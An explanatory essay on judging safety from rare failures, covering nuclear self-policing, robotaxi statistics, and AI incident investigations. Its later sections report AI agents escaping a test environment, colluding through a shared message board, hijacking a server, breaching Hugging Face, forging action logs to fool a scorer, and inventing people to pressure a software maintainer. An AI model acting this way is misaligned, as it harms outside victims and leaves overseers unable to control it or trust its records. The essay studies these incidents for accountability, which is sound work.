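Serious accidents are too rare to settle whether self-policing made US reactors safer, and reactors build up far less operating experience than airliners. US reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year) when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and had run for roughly 3,000 more by 2010 without another as bad. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would still have had about a 12 percent chance of falling in the first 400 of those 3,400 reactor-years. The long period without a comparable accident is therefore encouraging, but far from proof that the risk fell.

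It is even harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. *After Three Mile Island*, in The Nation, points out that the accident also led to more federal regulation and tougher enforcement, and traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify faults in particular plants. Utilities improved their training and control rooms over the same years. They also had a strong financial reason to keep plants running, and companies that specialized in nuclear power bought some of the worst plants.

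The oil industry offers a rough comparison. From 2004 to 2009, workers on offshore rigs died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission took this as evidence that safety depends on culture and regulation as well as on the nature of the work. European regulators required each company to show that it had a complete system for managing its risks, while the American industry had fought off such a rule for years.

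### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant, the source of the 1977 warning, found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the highly pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much faster than Three Mile Island did.

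INPO had been inspecting the plant for about twenty years by then. The NRC did no better. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner keep running it until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost to the owner of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. The plant then stayed shut for two years.

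Capacity factor can be a misleading measure of a plant's safety. A plant that puts off an inspection produces more electricity that year, which raises its capacity factor even though its reactor may be getting more dangerous. A high capacity factor can therefore reflect either good maintenance that keeps the plant running or neglected maintenance that has not yet caused a breakdown.

INPO's critics think it needs more outside scrutiny. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The industry rejected only one recommendation from the 1980s review, which was to publish the names of the best and worst plants. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent nine years in court trying to obtain INPO's reports and lost in 1993.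 Rees could write his book only because one utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, belongs to the federal government and had to release its INPO documents.

INPO defends its secrecy by arguing that people will not admit to problems if their words may appear in a newspaper. NASA's reporting system for pilots supports this to some extent, but NASA publishes the reports after removing the names. INPO keeps its grades secret even from researchers, so no outsider can test whether plants with good grades have fewer problems later. The secrecy is less harmful because INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, so the public does not have to rely solely on the industry's word.

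### An institute for oil companies

William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, told Reuters that a body like INPO could help if it was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). His commission found good reasons to try one, because oil companies had plenty of money, they needed the government's permission to drill offshore, and a single disaster had hurt them all.

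But it also found differences. Nuclear plants stayed in one place and used a few designs, while oil companies kept moving into deeper water with new equipment. Oil companies competed with each other and might not want a rival's engineers to see their technology. They also worried that cooperating could lead to accusations of breaking antitrust law.

The commission was most worried about who would run the new body. The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote the industry's safety standards but was also its chief lobbyist, and an industry representative complained that those standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". The commission said a safety institute must be separate from the API. The industry nonetheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the API in 2011.

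The commission also gave examples of self-policing without a regulator behind it. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest US investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. Its chairman ended the program in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Could AI developers police each other?

Four conditions for self-policing stand out in Rees's history and the oil spill commission's comparison. The utilities competed very little, their technology was similar, the public blamed all of them for one company's accident, and a strong regulator backed the institute. AI developers' technology is also fairly similar, but they meet the other three conditions poorly.

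In 1979 most utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer who helped another utility's plant was not helping a rival. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and Google engineers who inspected Anthropic's safety measures could learn how Anthropic trains its models. Competing airlines do share safety reports, but a report of a near miss reveals much less than an inspection would.

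The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is AI's closest equivalent to INPO. Its members develop common safety practices and have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The forum does not send teams to inspect its members or give them grades. INPO also began without grades, and added them when it found that some utilities were ignoring its advice.

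Independent auditors could avoid the problem of rivals inspecting each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims, with access to confidential information such as training processes and staff interviews. It also proposes a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry jobs. This is nearly the opposite of INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from the industry, and it shows how much harder it is to trust an inspector when companies compete. The waiting period would also make it harder to recruit the people who best understand the newest models, since they usually work for the developers.

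Shared lessons are more valuable when the technology is similar, and leading language models are similar enough to make many of the same mistakes. But they change too fast for inspections every two years to be enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend continuous automated monitoring between full audits.

The public does not yet judge all AI developers by one developer's accident. After Three Mile Island, the whole nuclear industry lost its prospects for growth, but Anthropic kept growing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and may have gained customers from OpenAI. A mutual insurer could make AI developers share the cost of accidents, as nuclear utilities did, but some insurers have been asking governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

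*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and lists common objections to the comparison: AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, it is digital and hard to detect, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. The difficulty of detection matters for self-policing. INPO can include every operator because nobody can run a power reactor in secret, but an AI institute could easily miss a small developer or someone using a downloaded model. Hatz argues that it is still useful to find out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Here, developers can use the comparison to see which parts of INPO they would have to replace.

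On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators would be more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work full-time at every nuclear plant, than the visiting teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They could see a problem while a model was still in training. But a resident inspector works for the government and can report to an agency with the power to close the plant.

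It therefore matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish what they find without the company's approval. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Embedding the same assessors in the company would give them better access but wouldn't necessarily make them more independent.

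On September 29 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one. The nuclear utilities avoided this problem by jointly paying for one institute, which no single company could replace.

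The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. An overseer can embarrass a company that breaks its promises, as INPO embarrassed Philadelphia Electric, but the accord gives him no power comparable to the NRC's power to keep Peach Bottom closed.

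## Robotaxis and the statistics of rare failures

US reactors ran for roughly 3,000 reactor-years after Three Mile Island without a comparable accident, and even that record did not prove that the risk had fallen. Driverless taxis pose the same problem, and the technology is younger. Their developers have also come closest of any in AI to learning from failures publicly, through crash reports, recalls and, from one company, published mileage.

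### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* were large, a long run without failure would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make the run a less than 5 percent chance, so the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies *(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, very nearly. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

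*p ≈ 3/n*

According to the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in 300 uses of a machine can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100 uses. The machine may fail far less often than that, or never, but 300 uses cannot show it.

Airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025. Showing by experience alone that a new airliner is at least that safe would require 16.8 million flights without a fatal accident. A thousand aircraft, each making five passenger flights a day, would take about nine years to complete them.

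Critical aircraft systems are much harder to test because they are supposed to average a billion hours between failures. Even if one ran without failure for the 114,000 years of the test that Downer describes, engineers would have only 63 percent confidence that it met this target. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years with a thousand units running at once.

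Two papers from 1993 applied this reasoning to software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the popular workaround of having separate teams write versions of the same program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. This is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence would take as much testing as the method was meant to save.

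Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit another way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers know only that a program has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50 percent. A year without failure is therefore fair evidence that the program will get through the next month, but very poor evidence that it will get through the next thousand years.

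*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars must travel to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If people did die, as they surely would over such distances, measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for nearly a hundred deaths at the human rate.

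### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several US cities with nobody at the wheel, according to the company's published safety data. That is almost exactly RAND's figure, but RAND's figure applies only to a record without a death, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. The company says its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

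Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence about them is better. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The number of injury crashes fell most at intersections, from an expected 404 to 15. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88.

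In three cities Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, so the rule of three applies directly. For each city, the table compares the highest rate consistent with zero such crashes to Waymo's estimate of the human rate.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest rate consistent with no crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
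| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that its cars cause fewer serious injuries there than human drivers do. Its record in Austin is just enough to support the same conclusion. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta either, but its cars could still be more dangerous than human drivers there, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance.

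Waymo chose the methods for these comparisons, though it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The comparisons cover surface streets, because its cars have driven few miles on freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human drivers in the comparisons include drunk and distracted ones, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver. Waymo also combines the miles from every version of its software. It correctly explains that dividing them up would leave too few for firm conclusions, but most of the combined miles may be weak evidence about the version now on the road.

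*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Because companies had to report even minor scrapes until a rule change in 2025, the study counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own result. The advantage varied considerably between cities. It was 35 percent in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, though on a small sample.

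The institute could not do the same for any other company, because companies do not have to disclose their mileage and only Waymo did. Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, had 50 comparable crashes in the data, but nobody can judge that number without knowing how far its cars drove.

### One release, 3,067 cars

Waymo designed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes registered itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

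Waymo described the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All 3,067 cars had it. Earlier software also included the feature for making way but had not caused this behavior, so the fleet's miles on that software did not reveal the defect. The first known case came on September 22, about a week after Waymo widely deployed the release. Its engineers found the cause in October. By November 17 they had updated every car, and there had been no collisions.

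This was a correlated failure of the same kind as the fault in the Airbus A320's software. A human driver who misunderstands the law on school buses endangers the children on one route, but Waymo's cars had the same fault in every city at once. The shared software also let Waymo correct the whole fleet in under two weeks once it had a fix, and no authority could correct all human drivers that quickly.

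The correction did not end the violations. Waymo's cars committed at least four more in Austin between the update and January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On January 12 one of them stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether its signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo's November update addressed a software error, so it could not have prevented this violation, which followed from the remote worker's mistake.

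In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

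Waymo has had to correct how its cars handle other unusual situations one at a time. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 cars after one failed to stop for a flooded road (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). It then recalled 3,871 because they could drive into freeway construction zones, which had happened at least 13 times (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of construction-zone incidents, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a fix.

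Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it includes none of these problems. A hundred million miles on dry city streets are also almost no evidence of how the cars handle floods. That evidence depends on how many flooded roads the cars have encountered, probably a small number.

Even so, robotaxis are the best example in AI of the cycle that made flying safe. Each failure does limited damage, a regulator learns of it, and the fix reaches every car. Whether the regulator gets a full account depends largely on the company.

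### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The human driver had started the accident, and an alert person in the robotaxi's place might also have hit the woman. But a person would have been much less likely to drive off with her under the car. Regulators and other driverless car companies most needed to learn about that second movement.

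California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise first showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise's staff had meant the video to show what happened and had not pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had interfered with some of the showings. The state suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

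Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behave after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false one, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Concealing the dragging probably hurt Cruise more than the crash did, which should encourage other companies to be candid. But the state found out because a second agency knew about it. If an AI developer's agent misbehaves inside the developer's own data center, the developer may have the only recording.

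### Exposure for frontier models

A chatbot gets far more use than any robotaxi, so developers can measure very precisely how often a popular model makes everyday errors, such as getting a date wrong. But they have to base the decision to release a model on much smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that answers 1,000 test queries without a failure could still fail as often as three times per thousand. At a billion queries a day, that would be up to three million failures daily.

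Few AI agents have ever been in a position to sabotage a power station or copy themselves out of a data center unnoticed, so there is little evidence of how agents behave in such rare, high-stakes situations. If a developer staged 30 of these situations and the agent behaved well in all of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in ten.

Running one staged scenario 1,000 times shows accurately how a model behaves in that scenario, but it counts as only one trial of how the model behaves in scenarios of that kind. Similarly, 1,000 copies of a model differ from 1,000 independent employees, because if one copy would take a bribe worded a particular way, all of them probably would.

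This also weakens the common safeguard of having one copy check another's work. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 tasks, and a checker misses one such mistake in 100. If their errors are independent, a mistake gets through once in 10,000 tasks. If the checker is a copy of the model, with the same blind spots, and so misses half of the mistakes, one gets through every 200 tasks.

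A new model also restarts the count, at least partly, as Waymo's August release did.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It had seven models try to break in, over 122 runs. On July 28 its security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

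Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson confidence interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. The rate differs greatly between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 percent | 11 to 35 percent |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 percent | 0.5 to 15 percent |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 percent | 0 to 7 percent (rule of three) |

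Neither 8 percent nor 21 percent is a reliable estimate of how often AI agents attack strangers. The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted to a single agent's sustained activity. The true intervals are therefore wider than the table suggests, by an amount that nobody can calculate without knowing which runs would have gone wrong on their own.

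The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it cannot yet say how far they understood that their targets were real. These runs therefore provide no estimate for ordinary uses, such as asking a filtered model to plan a holiday.

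The mistake in the instructions does not fully excuse the agents, since some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The result holds whatever the exact percentage, because one run is enough to show that a model can do something. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people.

AISI's own account shows why safety evidence has to be gathered again for each new model. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations, and admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

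### Forecasting failures before they happen

Developers want to estimate the risk of a failure that has not yet appeared in their tests. The rule of three treats each test as a pass or fail, but a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability that a given query will produce the bad behavior, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Two queries that both passed can have very different elicitation probabilities, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show that difference.

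Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst queries. The method measures how quickly the worst query's elicitation probability, *p*, rises as the sample grows, and extends the trend. Under a standard result about extreme values, each tenfold increase in the number of queries should multiply −ln *p* by about the same factor. Suppose *p* is 0.1 percent for the worst of 100 queries and 1 percent for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Assuming it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, a developer could predict, without running more queries, that *p* will be about 4.6 percent for the worst of 10,000 and about 13 percent for the worst of 100,000.

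Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close, and the method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time. A simpler method based on the average query underestimated it 72 percent of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down in multiple-choice questions, and the errors were fairly small.

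A tenfold margin of error is wide, but such an estimate is far better than concluding from 900 safe answers that there is nothing to worry about. The larger weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their queries after seeing what fails. The longest forecasts extended to only a thousand times the sample size, while real-world use may be a million times larger. The models were from 2024, and picking an answer from a list is very different from acting over many hours.

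A forecast also gives a developer no example to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for building a system that generates such examples, in the form of realistic transcripts of a model misbehaving in some rare way. It scores each method on measures including how many times it has to run the model, how realistic the transcripts are and how much of the range of misbehavior they cover. The behaviors are simple enough for a computer to recognize from the text, such as swearing or switching language.

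No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of running the model repeatedly, keeping the transcripts that show the behavior, and training a copy of the model on them. This baseline needs real examples, and collecting 100 examples of a behavior that occurs once in a million runs would take about 100 million runs, so it is least useful for the rarest failures.

Either approach requires someone to name the behavior in advance, and before July 2026, AISI had not thought it necessary to tell an agent not to deceive strangers.

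## The OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The damage was limited and the agents left an enormous written record, so the breach is a good test of whether people can investigate an AI failure the way they investigate a plane crash.

### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal server they all shared.

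The behavior began in training, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. On May 12 an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note on the shared server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By May 26 agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the server as a message board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access.

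On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the server. A security monitor raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents kept going until their traffic crashed the server on July 4. Responders discovered the takeover only after the crash. They rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and revoked the password the agents had shared. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

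On July 8, soon after the repair, agents reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found and shared working Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. From July 11 to 13, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to take over parts of its systems and copy private data and code.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 a monitor alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own research systems, which agents were also breaking into. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline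 of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack on July 21.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The June 27 alarm is the most important, because it came two weeks before the break-in. As with the 737 MAX after its first crash, people had the information and the power to stop but judged that they didn't need to.

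### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two outside organizations examine the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of models that may be misaligned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

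About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model from which OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test.

The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, but within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They wrote in their reasoning that the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by a shortcut. They therefore set out to fool the program, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

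Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues read later, contradicts Fortune (2026), which suggested in late July that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who had helped to investigate, said early on that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

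A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to their data. But no agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that had even considered it.

The August reports still differ about the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and found that about 60 percent were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent in solutions or other agents' records. They had little time to check this, and the two motives are hard to tell apart. The difference matters because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that want to learn how to fool the scorer.

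### A record that the agents could write to

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message board: over 70,000 messages and files | What agents told one another | Agents also used other channels, and some later gained the power to edit the board |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions | Which agent did what | Some parts are missing, and agents had faked entries in about 7 percent |
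| Chains of thought in those transcripts | The reasons that agents wrote down | The written reason may not be the cause |
| Interviews with nine OpenAI researchers | How OpenAI collected the data, and what its staff made of it | The researchers work for the company whose system failed |
| Reruns of the main model | Whether the same conditions produce the same behavior | OpenAI did not give the outside investigators access to the model |

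The log of actions corresponds roughly to an airliner's flight data recorder, and the chain of thought to its cockpit voice recorder. But pilots can't edit the flight data, while some of these agents found a way to make the log show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. But a better forgery would be harder to find, so investigators can't be sure they would have noticed one.

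Hugging Face's logs were valuable because OpenAI's agents had not written them and OpenAI did not control them. Hugging Face had seen the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents used for storage, which helped confirm who the attacker was. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, but there was no outside victim to keep a record of that break-in, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for nearly everything about it.

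The record was also too long for people to read. Many transcripts were several million tokens (word fragments) long. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 30 years to read full-time. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with free credits from OpenAI that they valued at about $400,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, was not a very good investigator. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the reviewing model wrote that the first review might have made the behavior sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved the behavior. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying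 to them, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had been. They also say they could not have done the investigation without AI in the time they had.

### Why the written reasoning may not give the cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the possible causes of an incident like this into system factors, such as how a developer trained the model; contextual factors, such as what the agent read while it worked; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction. To tell these apart, they want investigators to have logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

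The chain of thought is most useful for identifying the agents' cognitive errors. Without it, investigators would have seen hundreds of agents attack a company for no apparent benefit, and might never have guessed that the agents were looking for clues about a check that didn't exist. The chain of thought is also fairly good evidence of context, because agents commented on their impossible tasks and on the messages they received.

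It gives very little information about training. An agent wrote that it should continue because its peers were doing so, but that doesn't explain why a model would treat this as a good enough reason. Some agents joined in with hardly any argument, in the general hope of finding something useful. A model's written reasoning is also part of its output, and may leave out whatever determined the next action. Nobody can check that reasoning against the model's billions of weights the way Farnborough's engineers could check a theory about the Comet against a cracked piece of roof.

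The agents' reasoning was probably unusually frank in this case. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions but did almost nothing to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer that read everything would have seen both. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. One of their guesses is that the models had not learned to account for who might read their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. In that case, investigators could lose this source of evidence if developers began to punish models for what they write there.

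### How well the investigation explained the failure

The investigation had a good, though incomplete, record of the breach, but it did less well on remains and reproduction, the other two criteria used to judge the Comet inquiry.

The research model survived the incident undamaged, but OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the most informative experiments. Investigators could have run the model again without the impossible tasks, then without the message board, and then with one agent alone, to see which change stopped the misbehavior. A computer with no network connection could contain such tests, as the water tank at Farnborough contained the tests on the Comet.

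OpenAI found some good evidence about the conditions behind the breach without rerunning the attack. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Impossible tasks and long runs very probably contributed to the breach.

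OpenAI also looked for a cause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. Its staff reviewed old training records and found that this stage had rewarded similar behavior. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but exploited a gap in the setup and copied it. Another had no proper way to put a required time on a social media post, so it gave itself full control of the machine and used that to change the time. In one training run that contributed to the research model, this kind of probing became more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

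This explanation is convincing, but the evidence for it is correlational. A direct test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and put it in the same situation. OpenAI's report does not describe such an experiment, which would probably be expensive.

OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public products reduced this tendency more than a hundredfold. This suggests that ordinary users face much less risk than the July figures imply. As a rough estimate, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven attackers in the breach instead of 700. But a single agent found the credentials that the others used, so seven might still have been enough.

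### The outsiders could examine the agents but not the managers

Wijk and colleagues disclose the terms of their investigation. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything they read came from the last week. Fortune (2026) also noted the narrow date range. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse, and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

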